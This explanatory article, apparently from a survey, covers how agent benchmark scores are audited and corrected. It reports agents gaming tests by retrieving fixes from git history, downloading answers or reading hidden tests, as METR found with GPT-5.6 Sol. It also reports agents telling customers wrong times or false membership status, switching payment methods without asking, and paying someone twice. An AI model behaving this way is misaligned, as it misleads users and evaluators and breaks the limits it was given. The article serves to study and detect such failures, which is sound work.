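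Auditing every pass this way is expensive. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that audits a random sample of attempts and runs each confirmed test on all the other attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it recovered 72.4% of the refutations for 15.4% of the cost, since different attempts at a task often fail for the same reason.

### Closing access to the answer

Once an audit has found how agents reach an answer, the maintainers can repair the task. They usually check the repair by replaying the recorded exploit and confirming that it now fails and that the reference solution still passes. Luo and colleagues followed three tasks through repair and found that this check isn't enough. They distinguish *route closure*, where the recorded exploit no longer works, from *empirical channel closure*, where no new attempt reaches the protected information by any route.

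In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent searched the project's history, found the later commit that fixed the bug and read it. The task's configuration file also named that commit, but deleting the name would have left the commit in the agent's environment, because the software that ran the task ignored that field. Removing the history from the environment fixed the problem, and new attempts then passed legitimately.

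In an Agents' Last Exam task, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models had passed by downloading finished descriptions, each from a different repository. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off all external network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. That pass was legitimate, so the task can be solved honestly, but the original passes had made it look much easier than it was.

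The remaining task, also from SWE-bench Pro, shows most clearly that a repair can block one exploit and leave another open. The repair blocked the route through the git history, and the replayed exploit failed as intended. But the environment still contained a readable copy of the hidden test, and in a fresh run one attempt out of seven read it. After the researchers removed the copy, no further attempt reached the hidden test. A handful of clean attempts is weak evidence by itself. If agents take a route one time in seven, there is about a 29% chance that none of eight attempts will take it. The better reason to believe the repair worked is that the researchers knew which file had leaked and had removed it.

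*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, also reports that agents found fixes in the git history and over the network. The center's researchers patched the software that runs the tasks. The maintainers of the original SWE-bench have removed future git history from their environments, but the copies Cursor used predated that change, so evaluators should record which version of the environment produced a score. Maintainers can also look for weaknesses before agents find them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated scanner for exploitable graders, which reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

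### What to do with a cheating run

After an audit finds runs in which the agent cheated, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, half on short tasks and half on long ones. It cheats in 25 runs, mostly on the long tasks, and the grader passes all 25.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Honest failures | 8 | 22 | 30 |
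| Cheating runs | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Pass rate if cheating counts as failure | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Pass rate if cheating runs are dropped | 83% | 19% | 60% |
| Pass rate if cheating counts as success | 84% | 56% | 70% |

When cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the agent completes a task within the rules, which a company deciding whether to use the agent wants to know. The score is a poor measure of what the agent can do, because an agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had tried.

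The raw pass rate counts cheating as success, so it measures how often the agent passes the grader by any means. This can be the relevant measure if getting around restrictions is part of what the evaluator wants to test, as in some security work. Otherwise, it counts tasks as solved when the agent never produced a solution.

Dropping the runs is meant to show how well the agent does when it doesn't cheat, but it is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to how hard a task is for the agent. Here, dropping them removes 23 long runs and only two short ones, so the remaining 75 are easier on average than the original 100. If short and long tasks still had equal weight, the rate would be 51%, so the change in the mix of tasks accounts for nine of the 15 points that the agent gains over the strictest rule.

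METR ran into this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The three rules led to very different 50% time horizons:

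| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The table of 100 runs shows how the estimate can jump so far. The horizon is the task length at which the agent's success rate crosses 50%. If cheating counts as failure, the imaginary agent's rate crosses 50% between the short tasks and the long ones. If cheating counts as success, the agent still passes 56% of the long tasks, so the horizon lies beyond the longest tasks in the set and depends on how the fitted curve extends past the data.

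METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far above the 16 hours that its tasks can reliably measure, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours. The 11.3-hour figure, which looks more solid, still depends on METR having found the cheating, because any cheat it missed counts as a success under all three rules. It also depends on how often the model cheated, since an equally capable model that cheated less would probably score higher.

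The choice of rule decides how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it is not an independent measurement, and the time horizon could contribute little to it.

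METR's later work suggests that measurement has not become easier. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

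If an evaluator can still run the agent, blocking its access to the answers and rerunning the tasks is better than applying any of the three rules. In the invented example, such a rerun could put the pass rate anywhere from 45% to 70%, if the other runs came out the same. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro this way, replacing each project's git history with a single starting version and blocking all network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

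If Cursor had instead counted every retrieved fix as a failure, the score would have been 37% of 87.1, or about 32%. Assuming that its other passes held up, the agent solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved when it had to work without help. A large integrity gap therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks the ability to solve the tasks. On the robot task, however, only one of nine attempts after the repair was an honest pass, so an evaluator can't assume in advance how much of a score will remain after a repair.

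Blocking the network for a rerun also takes away documentation that an honest programmer would use, so cheating may not explain all of the 14-point drop. Jain describes the network filter as a best-effort control, and without another audit there is no guarantee that every pass in the rerun was free of cheating. Agents also looked for the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, so the result depends partly on the prompt.

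Even so, the rerun changed some comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had originally led Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by 79.2% to 76.3%, but it trailed by 71.6% to 76.1% in the closed environment. An evaluator who can't repeat the runs can at least publish the number of honest passes, honest failures and cheating runs for each group of tasks, so that readers can apply whichever scoring rule fits their question.

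## Checking for broken rules behind a correct final state

In a corrupt success, the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user along the way. This can happen without a leaked answer or a trick against the grader, so removing solutions from the environment or adding hidden tests won't expose it. To detect it, the evaluator needs the rules that applied and a record of what the agent saw, said and did.

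### Four comparisons within one attempt

Cao and colleagues call their method *Procedure-Aware Evaluation*. It starts from their division of an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages, and compares these with the written policy and with the data that the tools returned. There are four checks:

- Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the policy. An agent fails if it cancels a ticket that the policy says it may not cancel, or skips a required check.
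- Policy faithfulness compares the agent's messages with the policy. One agent told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that the airline doesn't offer.
- Execution consistency compares messages with actions. An agent fails if it announces a refund that it never issued, or makes a change that it doesn't mention.
- Data faithfulness compares messages with tool results, such as prices, dates and confirmation numbers.

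One attempt can fail several of these and still pass the benchmark. In one airline task, a customer wanted the cheapest economy flight the following day. Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flights with the right payment method, so the database matched the target. But the tool had listed the second flight's departure as 23:00, and the agent told the customer 5 p.m. The agent also switched to another payment method without asking when the one the customer had requested didn't work.

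Each check returns 1 if the attempt is clean and 0 if it isn't. Cao and colleagues add two more checks, on whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. They then multiply all six by the benchmark's own result $U$, which is 1 for a pass:

$$U' = U \times I_{\text{compliance}} \times I_{\text{policy faith.}} \times I_{\text{execution}} \times I_{\text{data faith.}} \times I_{\text{wishes}} \times I_{\text{questions}}$$

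If any score in the product is zero, $U'$ is zero for that attempt. The gated pass rate is the average of $U'$ over all attempts, so an evaluator has to multiply the scores within each attempt before averaging. For Mistral-Large-3 on retail tasks, multiplying the average scores gives about 10%, but the gated pass rate is 16%, probably because breaches tend to occur together in the same attempts, some of which had failed anyway.

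### How many τ-bench passes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The judge, GPT-5, read the policy, the task's reference information and the whole transcript, and had to name the turn where each failure occurred.

| Model and domain | Pass rate | Gated pass rate | Corrupt share of passes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
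|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

If $P$ is the pass rate and $G$ the gated pass rate, the corrupt share of passes is $(P-G)/P$. For Mistral in retail, that is (0.68 − 0.16) / 0.68 = 0.52 / 0.68, or 76%. This is larger than the 52-point drop from $P$ to $G$ because it is a share of only the attempts that passed, rather than of all attempts.

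The gate changes the ranking in retail. Mistral leads Kimi by 7 points on the ordinary pass rate but trails it by 11 on the gated one. GPT-5 stays first, but the share of retail tasks it completes on all four attempts falls from 58% to 24% with the gate. It completes 87% of the tasks at least once without breaking a rule, so it can follow the rules on most tasks but often doesn't.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 124 of them. Removing the seven false alarms lowers GPT-5's corrupt share in airline from about 27% to 25%, so they explain very little of the result. But the check covered only flagged passes, so it doesn't show how many breaches the judge missed, and the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts. If it missed more breaches in those than in other models' transcripts, its lead is partly an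 artefact, and the validation didn't test for that.

A few confirmed cases are also less damning than they sound. In one, GPT-5 never made a booking that the customer had just approved. The simulated customer had ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left in which to book. (The case still counts as corrupt, because the agent had earlier transferred the customer to a human colleague after she had refused a transfer.)

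### Why another study found so few violations

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports much lower figures for airline tasks from τ²-bench. In one set of runs, 1 of 152 passing runs broke a rule (0.7%), and in another, 10 of 189 did (5.3%). On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and records the agent reads, 71 of 570 passing runs broke a rule (12.5%).

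Much of the gap comes from what each study counts as a violation. On the airline tasks, Yu counts only tool calls that change data and break one of 16 rules written as code, so misquoting a price or inventing a policy is not a violation. Only 50 of the 131 airline cases that Cao and colleagues read by hand involved policy compliance. If only those had counted, about 11% of GPT-5's airline passes would have been corrupt, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's. Some of those cases were offers that the agent never carried out, such as a flight change that the policy forbids, and a check limited to data changes would pass them.

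The agents in Yu's runs were also less able or less likely to break rules. The 1 of 152 comes from runs with a live gate, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and blocks the forbidden ones, so it is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when nothing stops it. The other 189 passes came from runs without a gate, but Yu collected them while training a small model, Qwen3-8B, partly on examples of compliant work, and that training probably lowered the rate of rule-breaking.

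*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a companion paper, gives a better comparison. It tested an unprotected and otherwise untrained agent, built on the open-weight model gemma-4-26B, on the same benchmark. Under a similar set of coded rules, 17 of the agent's 98 airline passes (17%) and 52 of its 239 retail passes (22%) contained a violation. Yu himself cites the airline figure and concludes that the low rates are not due to the domain.

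Some forbidden writes already spoil the final state. If an agent cancels a ticket that it had no right to cancel, the database no longer matches the target and the attempt fails, so the violation never appears among the passes. The violations that do appear there are mostly correct changes made in the wrong way, typically without the customer's confirmation. The corrupt share therefore doesn't count violations in failed attempts, which also matter to a company whose customer lost a ticket. Of the unprotected airline agent's 353 writes, 66% broke a coded rule.

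AgentDojo checks the user's task separately from the attack, so an agent can do what the user asked, also do something an attacker asked, and still pass. This is why Yu finds more violations among passing runs there. In 26 of the 71 cases, however, the rules were too strict and forbade a call that the user had requested, such as paying an account number that appeared only in the user's bill. Leaving these out gives 45 of 570, or 8%.

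Finally, the result depends on how the rules are interpreted. The τ²-bench policies require the customer's confirmation before a change. Suppose the agent lists two changes, the customer answers "yes", and the agent makes both. Yu and colleagues count the second change as a violation because they require a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" covers everything the agent listed, their published rates imply that the number of passes with a violation drops from 17 to 9 in airline and from 52 to 24 in retail.

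They also asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 160 writes against the same coded clauses. It disagreed with the coded rules on 77 of them, and 43 of these disagreements were matters of interpretation. In another 30, the model got a fact wrong that could be checked in the transcript, such as treating future flights as already flown. In three, the coded rules had missed a violation, and one disagreement stayed unresolved. Coded rules are thus more reliable than the model on facts, but they enforce one reading of the policy without indicating that another exists.

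| Airline passes with a violation | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, three models | Actions and statements, judged by GPT-5 | 27%, 38% and 78% |
| The same passes | Policy compliance only | about 11%, 15% and 29% |
| Yu and colleagues, unprotected agent | Writes that break a coded rule | 17% |
| The same passes | The same, but one "yes" covers several changes | 9% |
| Yu, agent in training, no gate | Writes that break a coded rule | 5% |
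| Yu, gate switched on | The same | 0.7% |

Most of the gap between 78% and 0.7% can thus be explained without either study being wrong. Anyone who quotes a corrupt share should say which breaches it covers, who judged them and whether anything was blocking the agent.

The choice of measure can also change whether a safeguard appears to help. In retail, adding the gate lowered the agent's pass rate from 52.4% to 50.2%, so it appears to make the agent slightly worse. But the share of attempts that passed without a coded violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. With the looser reading of "yes", that share rose only from 47.1% to 47.8%, which is within the noise.

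### Changes outside the task

A policy usually lists what an agent must not do within its job, but rarely everything the agent should leave alone. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, looked for side effects in 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps that includes email, payments and a phone. They kept each task's original evaluator and added a second grader that reads the final databases, the log of tool calls and the agent's messages.

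In one task, the agent has to send 200 dollars to each of eight coworkers. Lia and Dipta made the first payment, to Alex, return a server error after the money had gone through. Claude Sonnet 5 met this error in several attempts. In one, it looked up its payments, saw that Alex had been paid, and paid the other seven. In another, it started again from Alex and paid him twice. Both attempts passed all eleven of the task's requirements, because the evaluator checks who received money and that each payment is 200 dollars, but not how many payments each person received.

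To grade side effects, an evaluator has to decide in advance which ones matter. Lia and Dipta use two definitions:

- A *boundary write* is an attempt to change something in an app that the task doesn't need, whether or not the app accepts it. Reading from such an app, or logging in to it, is allowed.
- *Collateral* is an effect outside the task's scope that nobody can undo. A fixed table says which operations are reversible, so a detour that the agent could reverse doesn't count.

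Averaged over 16 models, 1.5% of runs in the ordinary version of the tasks had collateral and 0.5% had a boundary write. Lia and Dipta then added up to four hazards to the same tasks: a message from a third party who wants the task changed, an injected instruction, a request that requires another app, and a write that fails ambiguously. Collateral rose to 20.0% of runs and boundary writes to 17.9%. A low rate of side effects on a benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark lacks such hazards. These rates cover all runs, including those that failed, so they aren't corrupt shares.

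The call log alone can make a run look worse than it was. In worlds that contained only the failing write, Lia and Dipta flagged runs in which the agent repeated a write without checking or never repeated one that had failed. Of the flagged runs, 41.3% had a duplicate effect. In another 51.2%, the app refused the repeated call, so no duplicate resulted. An evaluator can find careless retries in the log, but needs the final state to tell whether anyone lost money.

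### What a fuller state check can catch

An evaluator can catch some of these breaches without reviewing the trajectory. Counting payments per person would have caught the double payment, and a program can repeat that check exactly with almost no compute. It makes sense to have the state check cover as many breaches as it can and to use a judge for the rest.

| Breach | Could the final state reveal it? | Otherwise compare |
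|---|---|---|
| Paying Alex twice | Yes, by counting payments | |
| Texting a new password to a friend | Yes, if the snapshot includes the phone's sent messages | |
| Trying to write in another app and being refused | No | The call log with the list of permitted apps |
| Making a change before the customer confirms it | Only if the database stores the confirmation and its time | The order of messages and calls |
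| Giving a colleague false information about a customer | Yes, if the system stores the handover note | The note with the customer's record |
| Telling the customer a wrong departure time | No, unless the snapshot includes the conversation | The message with the tool result |

The false handover note comes from an airline attempt that GPT-5 passed. A customer with regular membership insisted that she was a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent had already retrieved her profile, which listed her as regular, but it still transferred her to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member". The attempt passed because the benchmark checked only that the agent had looked her up and had left the database unchanged. The colleague might then have granted compensation that she wasn't entitled to. If the system stored such notes as records, a short program could compare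 the membership stated in the note with the one in her profile.

A grader that compares a wider snapshot with a single target will more often fail agents for doing something harmless or helpful that the task's author hadn't foreseen. When checking for side effects, it is safer to look for particular forbidden changes than to require that nothing else has changed.

### How many rules, and how serious

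The idea of crediting only clean completions is older than Procedure-Aware Evaluation. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, proposed *completion under policy* for agents that work in a web browser. With $C_t$ for the completion of task $t$ (1 or 0) and $V_t$ for the number of policy violations during it, the score over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[V_t = 0],$$

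where the last factor is 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise. The benchmark attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business applications. Programs check most of them from the trajectory, for instance by looking for a forbidden page, a required sequence of clicks or a message that asks for the user's consent. The consent check compares the message with a template and tolerates small differences in wording, so an agent that asks in very different words could fail it.

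In tests by Levy and colleagues, three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, a drop of about 38%. A task counts as completed if any of three attempts succeeds, so the 38% counts tasks and isn't directly comparable with the share of attempts that are corrupt.

The score also depends heavily on the number of rules. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Any gate becomes harder to pass as rules are added. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of breaking each rule, 77% of its attempts are clean with five rules and 36% with twenty. The judge's errors also add up. If six checks each independently fail 2% of clean attempts by mistake, together they reject about 11% of them. Two gated pass rates are therefore comparable only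 if the evaluators used the same rules and the same judge.

Levy and colleagues also report a *risk ratio*, the number of violations of one kind divided by the number of rules of that kind. It helps show where an agent goes wrong, but a low ratio can also mean that the agent didn't get far. Of the three agents, WebVoyager had the smallest gap between completion (12.8%) and completion under policy (10.3%), which Levy and colleagues attribute to how rarely it reached a point where the rules applied.

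A more basic objection is that a binary gate treats all breaches alike. In one of the airline passes that Cao and colleagues read, Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and left out the exception for cabin upgrades. In another, Mistral charged 209 dollars to a customer who had agreed to pay 69. The gate scores both passes as zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting each violation by its operational risk.

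Weighting the violations solves this only if people can agree on the weights. Suppose two agents each pass 80 of 100 attempts. Agent A makes a minor misstatement in 40 of its passes, and agent B makes an unauthorised payment in 8. Let an unauthorised payment cancel all the credit for a pass, and a misstatement cancel a fraction $w$ of it.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass rate | 80% | 80% |
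| Binary gate | 40% | 72% |
| Weighted, $w$ = 0.1 | 76% | 72% |
| Weighted, $w$ = 0.25 | 70% | 72% |
| Gate on unauthorised payments only | 80% | 72% |

The binary gate puts A far behind, which few shop owners would consider fair. With weights, the order flips at $w$ = 0.2, and the evaluator can't determine from the transcripts whether $w$ should be above or below that value. A weighted average can also hide rare but severe breaches, as the safety score of Rabanser and colleagues does.

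A compromise is to let a breach fail a run only if it would disqualify an employee whatever else they did well, and to report other breaches as separate rates. Agent A then scores 80%, with a misstatement in half its passes, and agent B scores 72%. The evaluator should list the disqualifying breaches before the runs, and shouldn't choose them solely by whether the agent said or did something wrong. A single wrong sentence would have left the customer who was told 5 p.m. waiting at an airport for six hours, whereas a second attempt to set an alarm that was already set harms nobody.

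## Telling orderly work from trial and error

An agent can obey every rule and still reach the right final state by trial and error. Comparing its run with a single reference trajectory would also fail careful agents that work in a different order. *AgentLens* instead compares a run with several earlier successful ones. Another method, prefix executability, needs no reference and checks only whether each tool call was possible when the agent made it.

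### Comparing a run with earlier successes

*AgentLens* is a scoring framework by Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft. (A study of coding agents with different personas has the same name.) It scores runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified:

1. Fixed rules label each step as exploration (searching and reading), implementation (editing source code), verification (running tests or rereading an edited file) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The rules take the history into account, so opening a file can be exploration before the agent edits it and verification afterwards.
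2. The software merges several passing runs of the same task into a branching reference. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path, which splits where they take different routes. Two steps can count as equivalent if they read overlapping lines of the same file, for example, or search for the same thing with different tools.
3. It scores a new run from 0 to 100 against a reference that doesn't include that run.

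Coverage, the share of the best-matching path that the new run also visited, carries 25% of the weight. Another 40% depends on whether the run matched the reference's stages and steps, and in what order. Every pass gets 10 points just for passing. The remaining 25% is for coherence, which needs no reference. If a run has $a$ forward moves between stages, $b$ backtracks and $d$ blind retries among $n$ transitions, then

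$$\text{coherence} = \frac{a}{a+b}\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right).$$

Going from exploration to implementation is a forward move, and going from verification back to exploration is a backtrack. A *blind retry* repeats nearly the same action after a failure without finding out what went wrong. A run with six forward moves, two backtracks and four blind retries among twelve transitions scores 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.50. The formula also penalises an agent for reading more code after a failed test, which careful programmers often do.

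The researchers scored 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks. They called 20.2% of the passes ideal, 69.1% solid and 10.7% lucky. The lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Ranking the models by the quality of their passes rather than by pass rate changed every model's position. GPT-4o moved the most, from eighth place to third, but it passed only 35% of its attempts, so its new rank reflects only how it works when it succeeds. The rise doesn't seem to come from GPT-4o passing easier tasks, since it also ranked third on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved.

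### What the lucky label covers

A pass is lucky if it scores below 47. This number comes from a pilot set of 278 runs on ten other tasks, where 46.4 was the score that best separated passes from failures. The researchers rounded it up and applied it to a different score, with other ingredients and weights. They didn't collect runs that people considered lucky and then look for a score that picks them out. The 10.7% therefore depends on a line drawn for another purpose. (The boundary of 70 for ideal runs is, by the paper's own account, a reporting convention.)

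In the validation, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 single steps by stage and agreed on 96% of them. The fixed rules matched their consensus 93.8% of the time, which is good evidence that the software can tell a search from a test. But the annotators didn't judge whole runs, so the validation provides no evidence that a run scoring 45 was luckier than one scoring 50.

*AgentLens* also sorts the 122 lucky passes by what seems to have gone wrong, and the result is more varied than the name suggests:

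| Category | Passes | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 36 steps, of which 20 wasted |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12 steps with little overlap with the reference |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3 steps and no test |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 16 steps along a different route |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50 steps, many of them after the fix |

Only the brute-force and excessive-exploration runs resemble trial and error, and together they make up 47 passes, or about 4% of the total. An agent that fixes a bug in three steps and stops may be overconfident, but it isn't working by trial and error. The runs in the divergent group mostly did nothing wrong, and the paper attributes their low scores partly to gaps in the references. Excluding that group lowers the lucky share to 9.4%.

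Even the patches labeled incomplete may not be, because the label is based on their low overlap with the reference rather than on a failed test. If they are incomplete, the tests that accepted them are at fault, and new tests like those Yao and colleagues wrote would show this more directly.

One task, a bug in a Python library for web requests, accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, more than any other. *AgentLens* describes two of the runs on this task: a GPT-4.1 run that made no edit and a GPT-5.3-Codex run that only wrote a script to reproduce the bug. Neither should have passed, because SWE-bench requires at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Unless an edit is missing from the logs, the tests on this task passed without a repair, and how the agents worked had little effect on the result.

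The number of steps lost to blind retries, in which the agent repeats a failed action, is a clearer sign of trial and error than the overall score. Among runs with blind retries, lucky runs lost an average of 11.4 steps to them and ideal runs 2.7. Simply having blind retries was not a warning sign, since 39% of lucky runs and 45% of ideal runs had them. Total waste was not a warning sign either. Across all five kinds of waste that the software detects, ideal runs wasted about 13 steps on average and lucky runs about 7, largely because ideal runs were longer and more thorough. Anyone looking for trial and error should therefore count the steps lost to blind retries and read the runs that lost many.

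### Whether lucky passes are less repeatable

The word "lucky" suggests that the agent would probably fail if it tried again. *AgentLens* reports no test of this, although its data would allow one, because each model attempted each task about five times on average. For every lucky pass, an evaluator could calculate how often the same model passed the same task on its other attempts. The evaluator could then do the same for solid passes and compare the two rates. The comparison has to be between tasks of similar difficulty, because ten tasks produced 63% of the lucky passes.

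The paper does show that process scores are related to success in general. With the points for passing left out of the score, a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time. A simpler method that finds the most similar earlier success does slightly better, at about 81%, but it doesn't show where a run went wrong. We can't tell from either figure whether a disorderly pass is fragile. A hard task can produce more failures and more disorderly passes without the disorder causing the failures.

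In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied fixed detectors to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, from three coding agents with three models. One detector flags search loops, defined as ten or more searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test between them. It found loops in 41% of the successful runs and 56% of the failed ones. But the share of runs with loops also rose from 34% on the easiest tasks to 68% on the hardest, so task difficulty may explain much of the gap between successful and failed runs. Reading a lot of code before making an edit may also be the right way to approach a difficult bug.

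Their result on verification gives more reason to doubt the "lucky" label. Runs that ended without a test after the last edit were slightly more common among successes (63%) than among failures (58%). On the harder SWE-bench Pro, they were more common among failures. *AgentLens* lists missing verification as a problem in 94% of lucky passes, but by its own counts 65 of the 122 contained at least some verification. Skipping tests is bad practice in software maintenance whatever its effect on the score, and an evaluator can report it as skipped testing rather than as luck. Shu and colleagues recommend using such patterns to choose which runs to inspect, not to explain why a run passed or failed.

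### Checking whether each call was possible

With customer databases, calendars and similar tools, an evaluator can assess an agent's steps without defining a good route. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether the agent's calls could be carried out. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any record it refers to exists, and the current state permits the action. A program replays the calls in order and stops at the first one that fails these checks. No model judges the calls, and any sequence of valid calls gets full credit.

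The *first-error depth* is the position of the first invalid call. If a run has $T$ calls and all are valid, its depth is set at $T+1$. Suppose an agent has to delete a contact:

1. It tries to delete the contact using the phone number as the record's identifier. The tool rejects the call, and nothing changes.
2. It searches for the phone number and gets the real identifier.
3. It deletes the contact with that identifier.

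The task succeeds with a first-error depth of 1. An agent that searches first and then deletes has a depth of 3, because both of its calls are valid.

Three rates summarise many such runs. Let $q$ be the share of runs with no invalid call, $s$ the success rate of those runs, and $r$ the *recovery rate*, the success rate of runs with at least one invalid call. Since every run either has an invalid call or doesn't,

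$$\Pr(\text{success}) = qs + (1-q)r.$$

The first term is success without interruption and the second is success after an error. A final-state grader reports only their sum.

### Equal success by different routes

Rezaeian and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5.4 in four ways on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In each task, an agent makes a series of calls over several turns of conversation. The values of $s$ are approximate and calculated from the published rates.

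| How the agent worked | $q$ | $s$ | $r$ | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Wrote a plan but didn't have to follow it | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Followed an unchecked plan | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Followed a plan that another model call had checked | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.94 |

Final success is about 94% with either plan. With the unchecked plan, 47% of runs made no invalid call and all of them succeeded, while 88% of the other 53% succeeded despite an invalid call. With the checked plan, the 94% of runs without an invalid call all succeeded and the other 6% all failed. So about half the successes with the unchecked plan came after an invalid call, compared with none with the checked plan. Llama-4 Maverick is a more extreme case, because when it followed an unchecked plan, it passed 148 of the 200 tasks, 138 of them after an invalid call.

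The recovery rate can vary with the setup, even for the same model. GPT-5.4 recovered in 88% of cases with an unchecked plan, but in none of the 61 runs that went wrong without a plan. The plan may have led to errors that were easier to repair, or helped the agent recover. The zero for the checked plan comes from only 12 runs and is compatible with a true rate as high as 24%, so evaluators who publish $r$ should also publish the number of runs behind it.

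A run with an invalid call isn't always less likely to succeed. On ToolSandbox, another set of tool-use tasks, GPT-5.4 with an unchecked plan succeeded in 73% of runs with an invalid call and about 65% of runs without one. Checking the plan raised the share of fully executable runs from 48% to 94%, but final success was 63% instead of 69%. That difference could be chance, but the identity shows how it can arise. When runs with errors succeed more often than clean ones ($r > s$), turning the former into the latter lowers overall success if both rates stay the same.

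Checking plans does not always help. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, GPT-5.4 made no invalid call in 93% of runs with either kind of plan, and checking did not consistently help any of the three models tested. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made in advance becomes outdated once the customer starts answering. In a separate paired test, letting GPT-5.4 check up to five versions of the plan added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task and did not clearly change $q$.

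Executability is a narrow property. It would catch the refund agent's run that guesses order numbers, because the payment tool rejects wrong guesses. It would miss the run that refunds the toaster and then reverses the payment, since the tool accepts both calls. It would also miss the skipped identity check unless the tool required one. A high $q$ therefore means that the tools rarely rejected the agent's calls, which is easy to achieve when the tools check little.

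### When recovery is a strength

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists recovery after a failed tool call among the measures of correct tool use, so a higher rate counts in the agent's favour. This makes sense for an agent that searches documents or writes code in a sandbox. A failed command there uses some tokens and often gives the agent useful information, and even a programmer would have to work very slowly to avoid every error message. Tools also fail through no fault of the agent, and an agent that gives up at the first timeout is of little use even if it has few errors on record.

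But a success after an error can be a repair or a blind retry that happened to work. In tests with unreliable tools, *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) looked at the action right after the first failed call. Recovery depended on whether that action suited the fault, and neither retrying nor switching tools was better in general. Telling agents what was wrong with the tools helped a lot, so the paper identifies diagnosis as the main bottleneck. An evaluator can therefore check what changed between the failed call and the next one. Looking up a missing identifier is a repair. Sending the same call again is reasonable after a search times out, but pointless after "no such record".

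Some retries come from the agent's framework rather than the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that common agent frameworks have retries built in, and that a plugin for Google's framework repeats a failed call up to three times with added guidance. An evaluator should find out which retries came from the framework before crediting or blaming the model.
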